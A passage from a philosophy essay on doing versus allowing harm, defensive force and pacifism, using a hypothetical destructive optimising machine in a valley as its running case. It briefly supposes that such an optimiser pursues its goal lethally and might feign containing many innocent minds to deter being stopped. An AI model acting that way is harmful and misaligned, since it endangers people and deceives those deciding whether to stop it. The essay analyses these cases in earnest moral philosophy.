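| Removes the rock, unknowingly | 20% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Blocks Tom's escape, knowingly | 60% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Blocks Tom's escape, unknowingly | 40% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Fails to place a rock, knowingly | 10% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Fails to place a rock, unknowingly | 7% | 17% | 2.63 |

People treated John almost exactly the same whether he knowingly removed the rock or knowingly pushed the cart. If he removed the rock without knowing about Tom, they treated him like someone who had failed to help. Barry and colleagues conclude that enabling is a third category beside doing and allowing. But more than half of the participants said that John "enabled" harm when he unknowingly pushed the cart, even though a push removes no obstacle. The label seems to partly reflect how much people blame him. Fiery Cushman and colleagues had earlier found that moral judgements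 affect whether people call something doing or allowing. If so, we can't settle how much to blame the electrician by first agreeing on what to call his act, because our view of his guilt has probably influenced what we call it.

People still distinguish doing harm from allowing it in the clear cases. Eighty-three per cent said a knowing push was doing harm, while 10 per cent said the same of knowingly failing to place the rock. But they didn't think failing to help was fine. When John knowingly did nothing, their ratings for compensation were just above the midpoint, which fits Quinn's reading of the doctrine quite well.

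Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron had tested leniency towards omissions more directly in 1991. In one story, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat something that will make him ill. He either recommends the dish or keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Many participants judged the recommendation worse, although the intention and the result were the same. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, but the term implies that the participants are wrong. Someone who accepts the doctrine would say that the participants noticed a real difference, and a survey can't show who is right.

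Experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky are more worrying for the doctrine. They asked people to choose between treatments for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the certain option was "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble. When it was "400 people will die", only 22 per cent did, though the outcomes were identical. If our sense of doing and allowing depends on whether someone describes a death as a loss or as a missed gain, we have little reason to trust it.

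Kamm answers with a case in which everybody faces a loss. You are driving five healthy people to get anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach their town, and you can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person on the road. Running that person over still seems wrong. Her answer is convincing for a case this plain. Camilla Colombo, who regards the distinction between doing and allowing harm as a rule of thumb for spotting special responsibility, thinks it is less reliable in unusual or thinly described cases, and the case of a paperclip maximiser in a valley is unusual.

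### Why the makers are not bystanders

On most accounts the firm has done harm once the machine kills someone. Before then, the firm may still be able to prevent the killing, and it is less obvious what to call a maker who could intervene and doesn't. Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have discussed this as *letting oneself do harm*. In Hanna's main case, you put poison in a teapot this morning, and your victim will drink from it this afternoon unless you warn him. Staying silent lets this morning's act become a killing, but it isn't a second act of poisoning.

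Hanna thinks that if you can either warn someone whom your earlier act would otherwise harm or save five strangers from drowning, you must give the warning, although someone choosing only between saving one stranger and saving five should save the five. But he thinks you may not drive over an unconscious stranger, even if that is the only way to reach five people before they drink your poison. So on his view, failing to prevent harm from your own earlier act is harder to justify than merely allowing harm, and easier to justify than doing harm now.

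This gives the firm more duties than the teacher. It must put the valley ahead of other good causes, even those that would save more lives, and it should pay for boats, watchmen and repairs that nobody could demand of the teacher. But it has no more licence than the teacher to close the gate on the farmers, because its wish to undo its own mistake does not justify the deaths of forty other people.

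In *Letting Climate Change*, Charlotte Franziska Unruh argues that cases like these are common. A city council that bought cheap switchboards for its trams and refuses to replace them when they turn out to be faulty lets itself do harm, whereas a pressure group that could have pushed the council to act, but didn't, merely allows harm. She thinks institutions can remain responsible after the people in charge have changed, so new directors can't escape the firm's duty by pointing out that their predecessors built the machine. It is less clear whether a single engineer bears this duty, because Unruh requires that an agent's own behaviour could make a difference to the outcome.

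Persson doubts that any of this can be justified. Caring more about the harms you cause than about equal harms that others cause seems to him like moral self-indulgence, a wish to keep your own hands clean. Unruh takes the objection seriously, and suggests that we owe something special to people we have wronged by putting them at risk. This is a better answer than an appeal to clean hands, because it bases the firm's duty on the claims of the people in the valley, not on the firm's opinion of itself. The answer is weaker if the firm took every reasonable care, since it may not have wronged anyone. But Unruh points out that the intuition still holds when the poisoner meant no harm. She thinks you may leave five strangers to die and hurry back to your teapot even if you are only 75 per cent sure that you put arsenic in it, and the engineers are surer than that about the machine.

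The firm might say that somebody else would have built the machine anyway. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) describe an arms trader who can sell weapons to a murderous dictator, knowing that a competitor will sell them if he refuses. They think he should still refuse, because selling the weapons would make him an active party to the murders.

The firm might also say that the machine did the killing of its own accord. Quinn suggested that the doctrine needn't cover remote harms that are more directly traceable to the wrongful agency of others. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that we readily say Hitler and Stalin killed millions, although they did so through other people. It would be odd if acting through a machine it designed protected the firm from the charge of killing better than acting through a human accomplice would. It is still unclear how far this argument extends,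 and Woollard has argued that the responsibility of those who design and use machines depends partly on conventions that don't exist yet.

The case is harder if the firm has closed the gate but the water has not yet reached the farms. Reopening the gate would save the forty but put the ten thousand back in danger. Hanna thinks that if closing the gate was wrong, the firm must reopen it. Unruh suggests one could also argue that the firm must not reopen it, because the ten thousand are now safe and the firm may not endanger them again. Either way, the firm lets itself do harm to somebody, so the doctrine doesn't settle what it should do.

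### How much a bystander owes

The teacher built nothing and made no promises, but almost everyone accepts a duty of easy rescue. In *The Indispensability Argument for the Doing/Allowing Asymmetry*, Stefan Fischer includes among the basic rules of any moral community a duty to help people in dire need when this takes little sacrifice. Turning a wheel for one evening is a small sacrifice. If the gate harmed nobody, the teacher would have no good defence for not turning the wheel, even under the doctrine of doing and allowing harm.

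The doctrine matters when helping requires a large sacrifice. Woollard thinks that without it, morality would have to either allow us to kill to protect our own projects or constantly require us to make sacrifices to save strangers. Suppose the people who turn the wheel will probably drown. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 2008 that you needn't steer a runaway tram onto yourself to save five people. Perhaps we can demand more of somebody when ten thousand people are at stake. But even a person who thinks the teacher ought to risk her life would probably hesitate to blame her as they would blame the electrician.

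Thomson drew a further conclusion that makes closing the gate harder to defend. If you aren't obliged to die for the five, neither is a stranger on a side track, so you may not turn the tram onto him, because you would be forcing on him a sacrifice that morality doesn't require of him. The same argument would apply to forty farmers who aren't obliged to drown for their neighbours. William Fitzpatrick replies that morality can't demand such extreme self-sacrifice of anyone, but that the reasons for limiting the deaths remain strong and may permit us to sacrifice others where we wouldn't sacrifice ourselves. This sounds uncomfortably convenient for whoever is holding the lever. Still, most people think that the bystander may turn the tram, and Thomson thought so for more than twenty years.

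The tram was already heading for somebody, whereas closing the gate creates a new flood. The gate therefore resembles a case of Foot's in which you can reach five people before the tide does only by driving over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you may not do this. But the farmers live in the valley too, and if the gate stays open, each of them has a nine in ten chance of dying with everyone else. Closing it takes away their one in ten chance of surviving. It would still be a killing, as Sassan's was, but the farmers lose much less by it than the person on the path does.

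Whether the constraint against killing the farmers can ever yield depends on why we have it. Quinn argues that if others may kill you whenever they stand to gain more than you lose, your body belongs to the community and you have no real say over it. Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't show why rights against interference should come first, since one could also give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Woollard's later work tries to fill this gap by arguing that your body is truly yours only if others may not harm it and may not make unlimited demands on it for their own benefit. That idea explains both the farmers' protection and the teacher's freedom.

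Fischer argues instead that because people have limited attention, self-control and sympathy, they could not go on caring about a morality that treated every harm they failed to prevent like a harm they had done. A community therefore needs the distinction if its members are to follow the rules. Even if he is right, his argument is a reason not to hold people responsible for every distant misfortune, and it does little to excuse ignoring one enormous emergency nearby. Fischer accepts that some situations may take up almost all of a person's mental resources. His example is a medical researcher who discovers, the day before production starts, that her new drug causes severe harm, and her position is closer to the firm's than to the teacher's.

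None of these arguments requires an *absolute* constraint, one that no number of lives could override. Nye (2014), a critic of constraints, grants in *Chaos and Constraints* that the most plausible ones give way when enough is at stake. He thinks we may painlessly kill one person to save billions from dying in agony. On a *threshold view*, then, killing one to save five is wrong, killing one to save billions is permissible, and the line falls somewhere in between, though nobody has a principled way to say where. Forty against ten thousand also falls in between, so reasonable people who hold such a view could disagree about the gate, especially when the danger is uncertain.

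### The argument that we should do nothing at all

A person who stands aside often feels that doing nothing is at least safe, morally speaking. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that if the usual reasons for preferring inaction were sound, they would apply to nearly everything we do. Their *Paralysis Argument* goes like this:

1. Almost any act changes who is born. If you drive to buy milk, you slightly delay other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. On their estimate, an act that affects about 700,000 days of other people's lives has probably changed a conception.
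2. The people who exist because of you will go on to do good and harm. Some will cause fatal crashes that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and others will prevent them. The effects multiply with each generation.
3. You can't foresee any of this, so you should expect about as much harm as benefit.
4. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and also stronger than reasons to benefit people.
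5. There is no matching bonus for doing good yourself. If you can save one person with a vial of medicine or let someone else save five with it, you should let the five be saved.
6. So the deaths your act will cause count for more than the lives it will save, whereas the deaths and rescues that you would merely allow by sitting still cancel out.

In a simplified form, let *n* be the number of deaths you expect to cause in these unforeseeable ways, and also the number of lives you expect to save. Let *w* be how many times more a death you cause weighs than a life you save, and let *b* be the foreseeable benefit of the act, measured in lives. Sitting still scores zero, and acting scores

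n − w·n + b = b − (w − 1)·n.

If, for illustration, *w* is 2 and *n* is 1,000, you may go out for milk only if the milk is worth more than a thousand lives. Saving a drowning child isn't permissible either, since the child's descendants will make *n* larger. The only permissible course seems to be doing as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen mention the Jain ideal of *sallekhana*, in which a person fasts to death to avoid harming any living thing, but they don't recommend it. They think the conclusion is absurd and that some part of the usual view must be rejected.

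Nye had reached a similar result using chaos theory, in which small disturbances such as the beat of a butterfly's wings can lead to a tornado. He concluded that constraints on harming are implausible because they would require each of us to waste away.

The natural reply, and something like James Lenman's view, is that effects nobody could foresee don't count. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foreseeable" can mean. If it means "above some fixed probability", then we could ignore a risk just below the line whether it threatened one person or a million, which is clearly wrong. Not knowing who the victims will be is no reason to discount the harm either. In one of Nye's cases, a dictator will shoot five people unless you either shoot one innocent person yourself or press a button that sends robots to kill four others, chosen from everyone in the world. It would be ridiculous to prefer the button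 because you don't know who the four will be.

Others say that such long and tangled chains of causes don't amount to *doing* harm. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a stage magician's box, which contains millions of unknown mechanisms. If you press its button, the person in the middle of the front row will die. Nobody understands what happens inside, but whoever presses the button still kills that person.

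Sitting still may not count as merely allowing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move, you harm her by staying where you are. On Bennett's account, keeping perfectly still is a very specific way to behave, so you bring about whatever depends on it. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that the earthquake case is unusual, and that if their argument doesn't require stillness, it will require something nearly as bad, such as a life without plans.

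A more promising reply is that your trip for milk makes nobody's prospects worse, since any given person is as likely to gain from it as to lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Unruh argued in 2023 that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act increases somebody's risk of harm, judged beforehand. This condition covers the magician's box, which greatly increases the risk to the person in the front row, and the robots, which slightly increase everyone's risk.

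An ambulance case that MacAskill and Mogensen borrow from Kamm is difficult for Unruh. The ambulance's on-board AI prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more deaths among the patients than it would prevent. Everyone in town is as likely to be a patient as a pedestrian, so the ambulance lowers everyone's risk, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think the town may not use it. Someone who accepts Unruh's reply will probably have to say that the town may use it. That seems tolerable, since we already accept vaccines that very rarely kill because they make each person safer.

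MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another way to avoid paralysis. An act that aims to improve the very long-run future has expected benefits on the same scale as the unforeseeable harms, so it could be permissible. But then nearly everything we do would have to serve that aim, which is extraordinarily demanding. One of their examples is preventing human extinction, so a person who avoids paralysis this way would have a strong reason to stop a destructive optimiser and no reason to stand aside.

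No one can consistently follow a general preference for inaction. The resident who says she will not touch the gate because acting might harm someone also drives to work, has children and sells wool to strangers. If she thinks these acts are permissible despite the unforeseeable deaths that follow from them, she can't object to closing the gate merely because doing so harms people. She needs a reason that applies to closing the gate but not to driving to work.

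On Unruh's account, she has an objection to closing the gate because it raises forty identifiable people's chance of death from nine in ten to certainty, whereas her drive to work does not raise anyone's risk in a similar way. This gives her no objection to refusing the machine steel, cutting its cables or evacuating the farms before anyone touches the wheel, unless one of these puts somebody at greater risk.

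## Defensive force and pacifism

Cutting the machine's cables or closing the floodgate would be a use of force. Few people other than strict pacifists deny that people may use force, even lethal force, against someone who is trying to murder them. Explaining why is much harder, and the usual explanations differ on attackers who can't help what they do, and the machine may be one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) starts from people's strong right not to be killed, so a justification for killing an attacker has to explain why his right doesn't rule it out. On a *lesser-evil justification*, the person harmed keeps his right, but something far more important outweighs it. An example is turning a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one workman. The workman did nothing to deserve this, and most people think his family has a claim to compensation. On a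 *liability justification*, the person has no right against the harm in these circumstances, usually because of what he has done. A man who attacks a rival out of jealousy is liable to defensive force, so he has no grounds to complain of it and isn't entitled to fight back.

The farmers below the floodgate are not liable to be harmed, so harming them by closing the gate is wrong unless it is the lesser evil.

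### Necessity and proportionality

Even a liable attacker keeps some protection against defensive force. *Proportionality* requires that the force not be excessive for what it protects. If Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only with a flamethrower, Victoria has to accept the slap.

McMahan applies a different standard to bystanders. Suppose a man can save himself only with a grenade that will wound both his attacker and a passer-by. Under what McMahan calls *narrow* proportionality, he may do the attacker more harm than he would have suffered. Harm to the passer-by must meet the *wide* standard, which requires the good achieved to be much greater than the harm. In the valley, closing the gate has a 72 per cent chance of saving each resident, so it can be expected to save about 180 people for every farmer it drowns. That is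 a far better ratio than the trolley's five to one. But closing the gate, unlike diverting the trolley, creates a new danger, and those who think this matters will want a larger ratio.

*Necessity* requires defenders to use the least harmful means that will work, taking into account each option's chance of success. If killing an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of saving you and breaking his arm has a 10 per cent chance, killing him seems necessary, but it may not be if breaking his arm has a 70 per cent chance.

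Suppose that cutting the machine's cables would hurt nobody and had an even chance of stopping it for good. Cutting them instead of closing the gate would be a mistake, because it would leave 4,500 expected deaths against about 1,840. But the people could cut the cables first and close the gate only if that failed, which brings the figure down to about 920. Necessity then forbids going straight to the gate. The attempt might warn the machine and make the gate less likely to work. If the gate's chance of success falls to *q*, expected deaths are

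½ × (40 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 10,000),

which is still below 1,840 provided that *q* is above about 60 per cent.

Delay complicates this. If a man who could stop his attacker with either a Taser or a gun destroys the Taser, killing the attacker becomes his only way to survive, but he made it so himself. People who do nothing for eleven months, while harmless measures might still work, and then drown forty farmers in the twelfth are in a similar position. By then the deaths may be the lesser evil, but the people who waited share the blame for leaving themselves no better choice.

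Harm to a liable person also counts for less than harm to someone who isn't liable. McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense* holds that a victim ought to break his attacker's arm rather than do a smaller harm to a bystander. So if the people in the valley could spare the farms by sending the water through the offices of the firm that built the machine, they should, even if this did more damage.

The firm's people might be liable to worse than that. Suppose one person makes arrows, another dips them in poison and a third shoots them at a victim, who can save herself only by killing one of the two helpers. Most people think she may. Merchants who knowingly sell the machine steel might also be liable, even if no single sale makes a difference. If 110 people are each paid to pour a litre of water into a bath in which someone is drowning, and 100 litres are enough to kill him, no single litre makes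 a difference, but it seems that he may kill one of them to escape. Some philosophers reply that killing the makers and suppliers of a threat is harder to justify than killing the one who carries it out. A merchant who had no idea what the steel was for is a much less plausible target.

Philosophers disagree about whether the farmers may fight back. Suppose the workman on the side track could stop the engineer from turning the trolley by blowing up the switch and killing her. Many people feel that he may, since he isn't liable to be killed. Jonathan Quong agrees, at least if this doesn't stop the rescue of the five. McMahan thinks he may not kill her, though he may jam the switch without harming her. Helen Frowe thinks he may do neither. She argues that if morality requires the engineer to save the five, it can't also permit the workman to stop her. On McMahan's view, a farmer who padlocks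 the gate to save his own life does nothing wrong, although ten thousand people may die because of it.

### Threats that nobody chose

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined you trapped at the bottom of a well. The wind has blown someone over the edge, and unless you vaporise her with a ray gun, she will crush you and survive the fall. She is an *innocent threat*, someone who endangers others without being to blame. Nozick asked whether you may fire but left the question open.

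Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks you may kill the falling woman to save yourself. In another of her cases, a truck driver is trying to run you down because a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. She thinks you may blow up the truck, just as you could if he were sane and wicked. On her *causal account*, people lose their right not to be killed if they will otherwise violate yours. The falling woman will violate your right by killing you, whether or not she acts.

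Critics object that a falling stone would then violate your rights too, which is absurd. A defender of Thomson can reply that only moral agents have duties, so only they can violate rights. A more damaging objection concerns people who are merely in the way. Someone who maliciously blocks your escape from a fire seems liable to force. If blame is irrelevant, someone who blocks it by accident should be liable too, yet Thomson thinks you may not kill that person.

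Michael Otsuka and McMahan hold that only people who are morally responsible for an unjust threat are liable. Otsuka requires that they be of sound mind, in control of what they do and aware that it is dangerous. The falling woman meets none of these conditions in her fall, so she has the same protection as a bystander, and you may not kill her to save yourself. But McMahan thinks you may kill a careful driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of hers, because she chose to drive knowing it was risky. Many people think this gives too much weight to a little bad luck.

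The machine is hard to place on this view. It controls its actions and knows that they will kill people, but whether it is of sound mind depends on whether soundness requires being able to respond to moral reasons. If planning well is enough, the machine is responsible and liable. Otherwise it is more like the drugged driver, since it didn't choose its goal and nothing anyone said could lead it to care about the people in its way. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) describes an intermediate group, *minimally responsible threateners*, which includes people who do harm under duress and people whose impairment makes it extremely difficult to recognise and act on what they ought to do. It seems natural to count the machine among them, though its difficulty is only in acting on what it ought to do, not in recognising it.

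All this assumes that the machine is someone. If there is nothing it is like to be the machine and it has no moral status, destroying it needs no more justification than breaking up a falling stone. The people of the valley would owe an explanation only to the farmers and to anyone who owned the machine. If it can suffer but isn't a person, its pain still counts. People may kill a rabid dog that is attacking a child, although the dog has done nothing wrong, but they shouldn't do it slowly if a quick way will work. If the machine is a person and wholly innocent, Otsuka's view gives it a bystander's protection. Destroying it in the valley would still be permissible, because a lesser-evil justification can override a bystander's right, and one life against ten thousand is a strong case for doing so.

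So the argument about innocent threats doesn't change the verdict on a single machine, but it would if the machine contained many minds. Suppose it runs a million copies of itself, each a person who can suffer and is unable to help having its goal, and stopping the machine would kill them all. If the copies are liable, Frances Kamm's way of judging proportionality permits the defence. She compares what the defender does to each attacker separately with the wrong that the defence prevents, so the number of attackers killed can't make the defence disproportionate. If the copies aren't liable, the people of the valley would be killing a million innocents to save ten thousand, which can't be justified as the lesser evil.

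Quong's view could allow the valley's people to defend themselves. He thinks that each of us may give extra weight to our own life and to the lives of those we love, and that this sometimes permits killing an innocent threat. But the copies may give extra weight to their own lives too, and could defend themselves with equal right. A stranger from the next town would have no such permission to help either side. Critics add that this kind of permission is hard to limit. If I may kill an innocent person because my own life matters more to me, it isn't obvious why I may not trample innocent bystanders as I run from a fire. Quong and others have proposed limits, but these lead to some odd verdicts too.

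People who claim that the machine contains many minds should be able to show it, because an optimiser would gain a great deal by seeming to contain many innocent ones.

### Giving up other people's defence

Few would say that someone attacked in the street wrongs anybody by deciding not to fight back. Defending someone else, however, often seems to be a duty, at least when it requires little sacrifice from the defender. Cécile Fabre has argued for a duty to kill culpable attackers in some such cases.

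Philosophers disagree more about whether this duty extends to killing innocent people as the lesser evil. Several, including Thomson before she decided that nobody may turn the trolley, have held that the engineer may turn it but doesn't have to, because she can't be morally required to kill the workman. Frowe disagrees. She argues that if turning the trolley is justified, the engineer can save five people at no risk to herself and without disproportionate harm to anyone, and we normally have a duty to help in such cases. If she is right, a person in the valley who admits that closing the gate would be permissible has no good reason to refuse, apart from the burden on herself. Having killed someone is a serious burden for most people, which may be why saving five lives doesn't seem enough to require it. It is much less plausible that a person's horror of becoming a killer outweighs thousands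 of lives.

People who refuse to help when it would be easy may even become liable to defensive harm themselves. Suppose Sally could pull a drowning man out of a river but doesn't want to get her shoes wet. He can save himself by knocking her in with a rock, but she would lose a finger. Some philosophers think he may do this, although she had no duty to give up a finger to save him. On that view, the people in the valley could take the teacher's boat without asking if she stayed at home because she wanted a quiet evening.

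Victims can also refuse to be defended. Suppose some residents say they would rather die than have the farmers drown for them. Several philosophers think rescuers must respect this, and Jonathan Parry has worked out what it means for groups. On his view, rescuers should leave out the benefit to those who refuse and ask whether the benefit to everybody else is still enough. If saving five people in a lift would justify killing a bystander but saving four would not, a single refusal makes the rescue wrong. In the valley, many more people could refuse before the benefit became too small. If the gate must save five people for each farmer it drowns, it must save 200. Each resident gains a 72 per cent chance of survival, so the gate might still be justified if all but 278 residents were pacifists who refused its protection.

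Children can't validly refuse to be defended. Parents can refuse defence for themselves, but a parent who refuses it for a child gives up a protection that belongs to the child. The same is true of a council that decides not to defend a town, or of the valley's paid guard if he decides not to raise the alarm. Thomas Aquinas held that the clergy should not fight because fighting was unsuited to their calling, not because it was sinful. That rule makes sense only if somebody else protects the people the clergy won't fight for.

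Three times a doctor prescribed animal food for Gandhi's wife or one of his children, and each time Gandhi was prepared to see the patient die without it. Writing about Gandhi's autobiography, Orwell remarked that for Gandhi the limit to what we will do to stay alive was "well on this side of chicken broth". He added that Gandhi always let the patient choose, though apparently with a good deal of moral pressure. That choice matters enormously when the patient is an adult, but it is hard to believe that it matters as much for a sick child whose father has made his own wishes plain.

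### What pacifists believe

Pacifism is the best-developed defence of refusing to fight a destructive enemy. PhilPapers distinguishes an absolute form, which holds that violence can never be justified, from contingent forms, which hold that it might be justified in principle but that existing practices never meet the conditions. Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* defines the absolute view as the view that one may not kill another person under any circumstances, whatever good would come of it.

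Norman (1988), in *The Case for Pacifism*, takes a position close to contingent pacifism. He thinks respect for human life creates a very strong, though not necessarily absolute, presumption against killing, and that neither the traditional conditions for a just war nor the good a war might do can easily override it. Contingent pacifists tend to use the word "innocent" differently from just-war theorists. As McMahan explains in *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, the traditional view is that people are immune from attack because they pose no threat, whereas contingent pacifists generally think people are immune unless they are responsible for a wrong. A frightened conscript who believes his government's lies poses a threat but may not be responsible for it. If many soldiers are like him, even a war of defence kills many people who have done nothing to lose their rights.

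That is a good argument against most wars but a weaker one against closing the gate, because the machine has no conscripts. The only innocent people the valley's action puts at risk are the forty farmers. A contingent pacifist could decide that drowning them is too much, but she would have to base that conclusion on the figures for this case rather than on the history of war.

An absolute pacifist in Nagel's sense can't drown the farmers, but she can cut the cables as long as the machine isn't a person. She can also refuse to sell it steel, sabotage its mill at night and carry the farmers' furniture to higher ground. Someone who did all this would be intervening vigorously. Pacifism supports standing aside only if it forbids every kind of force, or if the only way left to stop the machine involves killing people.

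In *Pacifism* (1965), Jan Narveson argues that pacifism contradicts itself. By pacifism he means the view that *nobody* ought to resist violence with force, not merely a dislike of violence or a personal refusal to use it. Pacifists say that violence wrongs its victims, so victims must have a right not to suffer it. But Narveson holds that having a right means having a right to prevent others from infringing it, with as much force as that takes. On his account, it is therefore contradictory to say that you have a right to your life but that nobody may ever use force to protect it.

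Tom Regan, who thought pacifism false, replied in 1972 that it was at least coherent, and Victoria's flamethrower helps show why. She has a right not to be slapped, but she may not use the flamethrower even though nothing else would prevent the slap. So a right doesn't include permission to use whatever force is necessary to protect it. Everyone who accepts proportionality thinks defensive force has a limit, and the pacifist sets that limit lower than most of us do. Rights still have plenty of content on the pacifist's view, since they give other people duties and entitle the victim to lock the door, run away, call witnesses and demand an apology.

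The charge works better against a pacifist who objects to violence only because it is terrible and there should be less of it, since she should welcome a little force that prevents a great deal. A pacifist who believes in a constraint against doing violence avoids this problem because she isn't committed to minimising the total. In *The Resurrection of Radical Pacifism*, Hereth (2019) defends a more thorough version, which denies that anyone is ever liable to harm. On that view, an attacker keeps all his rights while he attacks. This is consistent, but it implies that a woman who shoots the man strangling her daughter violates his rights. Most people would reject the theory rather than accept that.

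### Anscombe's objection

Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher, thought pacifism did most of its damage to people who weren't pacifists. In *War and Murder* (1961), she argued that the worst temptation in war is to kill the innocent, meaning people who take no part in an unjust attack or in supplying it. Those who grow crops and make clothes are innocent even if their work helps the enemy survive. She held that a government may kill attackers, but that deliberately killing the innocent, as an end or a means, is murder.

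Pacifism, she says, teaches people to see no difference between shedding innocent blood and shedding any blood. Most people who accept this still think that a country has to fight, so they conclude that fighting is wicked but unavoidable, and then see no reason to rule out other wicked acts. She compares this to a society that required honest people to be poor. People would admire the ideal, admit that they couldn't live up to it, and then swindle as much as was convenient. She thinks something similar lay behind the Allied bombing of whole cities.

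The argument is clever, but she gives little evidence for it. She admits that pacifism wasn't the only cause, and that in many places and times armies took massacre for granted long before there was any considerable pacifist movement. Bombing crews may have stopped distinguishing a factory from the streets around it without any influence from pacifists. Her warning is still useful in the valley. People who think any attack on the machine is an atrocity may not bother to evacuate the farms once they decide to attack.

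Her own principles probably allow the gate to be closed. The flood isn't what would stop the machine, and the plan would work just as well if the farms were empty, so the drownings would be a foreseen side effect. She insisted on this distinction, but also that people easily abuse it by telling themselves they don't intend what they plainly do. If the council flooded the farms *because* the farmers were feeding the machine's repairmen, she would call it murder, even if the council told itself the deaths were a side effect.

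### Gandhi and Orwell

In July 1940, after the fall of France, *To Every Briton* (Gandhi, 1940) asked the British to lay down their arms and invite Hitler and Mussolini to "take what they want of the countries you call your possessions". If the invaders wanted their homes, the British were to move out. If the invaders wouldn't let them go, they were to allow themselves, "man, woman and child", to be slaughtered, while refusing allegiance.

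Gandhi was asking the British to act, by a method he called non-violent non-cooperation and thought braver than soldiering. He later denied that he had advised "cowardly surrender". According to the biography *Mahatma*, he wanted them to give up everything inessential and so gain the strength to die for what was essential. But his appeal included children, who could neither accept nor refuse it.

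Gandhi gave some arguments that don't depend on his religion. He said Britain could win only by becoming more ruthless than the Nazis, and that no cause that demanded such inhumanity could be just. Anscombe blamed pacifists for this belief that anyone who fights at all must fight without limits. The Allies did go on to burn cities full of civilians, which bears out part of Gandhi's prediction, but they also shut the death camps and didn't build any. Gandhi also claimed that he had practised non-violence for over fifty years and knew of no case in which it had failed. He blamed apparent failures on his own imperfections, which makes the claim impossible to test.

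Orwell, who had fought against fascists in Spain, answered this way of thinking in an exchange with three British pacifists in the American magazine *Partisan Review*. In *War and Pacifism*, Orwell (1942) wrote that "Pacifism is objectively pro-Fascist", because anyone who hampers one side's war effort automatically helps the other. He thought it an illusion that one could remain aloof while eating food that sailors had risked their lives to bring. He agreed that a German pacifist would be objectively pro-British, and said this was why Germany didn't allow pacifists. Despotic governments, he said, can put up with moral force "till the cows come home", but they fear physical force.

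The pacifist D. S. Savage replied in *Partisan Review* that Orwell had a politician's outlook. He said pacifism was a moral phenomenon that springs from the individual conscience, and that programmes and organisation were secondary. This is a fair defence of pacifists' sincerity, but it doesn't address Orwell's claim about what happens if enough people follow their conscience into pacifism while the other side's army keeps advancing.

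In December 1944 Orwell attacked his own argument that pacifism helps fascism regardless of the pacifist's intentions. Student Activism's *Orwell Repudiates "Pacifism Is Objectively Pro-Fascist"* (2010) reprints the newspaper column, in which he admitted that he had been guilty of ignoring opponents' motives on the grounds that only "objective" actions matter. He called this habit dishonest, and also impractical, because people who ignore motives can't predict behaviour. For example, if a German agent approaches a pacifist who has access to military secrets, the pacifist will sell his country if he secretly favours the Nazis, but not if he is honest.

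Orwell let stand his claim that obstructing a war effort helps the enemy, but withdrew the inference that a pacifist's feelings about fascism therefore don't matter. Both points apply to the valley. A resident who won't help close the gate makes the machine more likely to win, whatever her reasons, but her neighbours can judge from those reasons whether she will warn them if the machine offers her money for the key.

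His essay "Reflections on Gandhi" (1949) is more generous. Orwell thought every pacifist had a duty to say what should have happened to the Jews, and he had never heard an honest answer from a Western one. According to the biographer Louis Fischer, Gandhi's answer in 1938 was that the German Jews should commit collective suicide, which would have roused the world against Hitler. After the war Gandhi said that they had died anyway and might as well have died significantly. Orwell found this honest. He wrote that people who won't take life must often be prepared for lives to be lost in some other way, and Gandhi had admitted that resisting a Japanese invasion without violence might lead to several million deaths.

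Some philosophers who are not pacifists have a comparable idea. When a gang has surrounded a man and will certainly kill him, shooting one or two of them first won't save him, so it seems to fail the test of necessity. Many people still think he may shoot. Daniel Statman suggests that he is defending his honour, and others call it a form of protest. Gandhi wanted victims to express the same kind of meaning nonviolently. In both cases the victims must choose this for themselves, and it is terrible to recommend it to them from a safe distance.

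Orwell's main objection was that Gandhi never understood totalitarianism. The British had treated him fairly gently, and he could always command publicity. "Arousing the world" works only if the world hears about it, and Orwell couldn't see how that could happen in a country where the regime's opponents vanish in the night. He also doubted Gandhi's assumption that everyone is approachable and will respond to a generous gesture, which he thought untrue of lunatics and perhaps of Hitler. The machine would understand a generous gesture and use it to get more steel. Orwell did credit Gandhi with a great deal, since the British left India without a war, which hardly anyone had predicted even a year or so before.

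### How non-violent campaigns win

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who had studied terrorism and revolutions, initially shared Orwell's view that only force achieves major political change. Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019) describes how a workshop prompted Chenoweth to test this view with Maria Stephan. The two spent two years collecting data on campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or free a territory, then examined nearly 160 variables. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result.

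*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) covers 323 campaigns and reports that 53 per cent of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. When the government cracked down, non-violent campaigns were about six times as likely to succeed as violent ones.

The comparison has weaknesses. Peaceful movements that a government crushes in their first week may never grow large enough to enter such a data set, which would make non-violence look more successful than it is. People may also take up arms because they face the worst regimes or because peaceful protest has already failed, and then their defeats are weak evidence about which method is better. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that many campaigns classed as non-violent had included riots and stone-throwing, so some of the successes did not meet Gandhi's standard of non-violence.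 These objections cast doubt on the exact figures more than on the basic finding that unarmed people often bring down armed governments.

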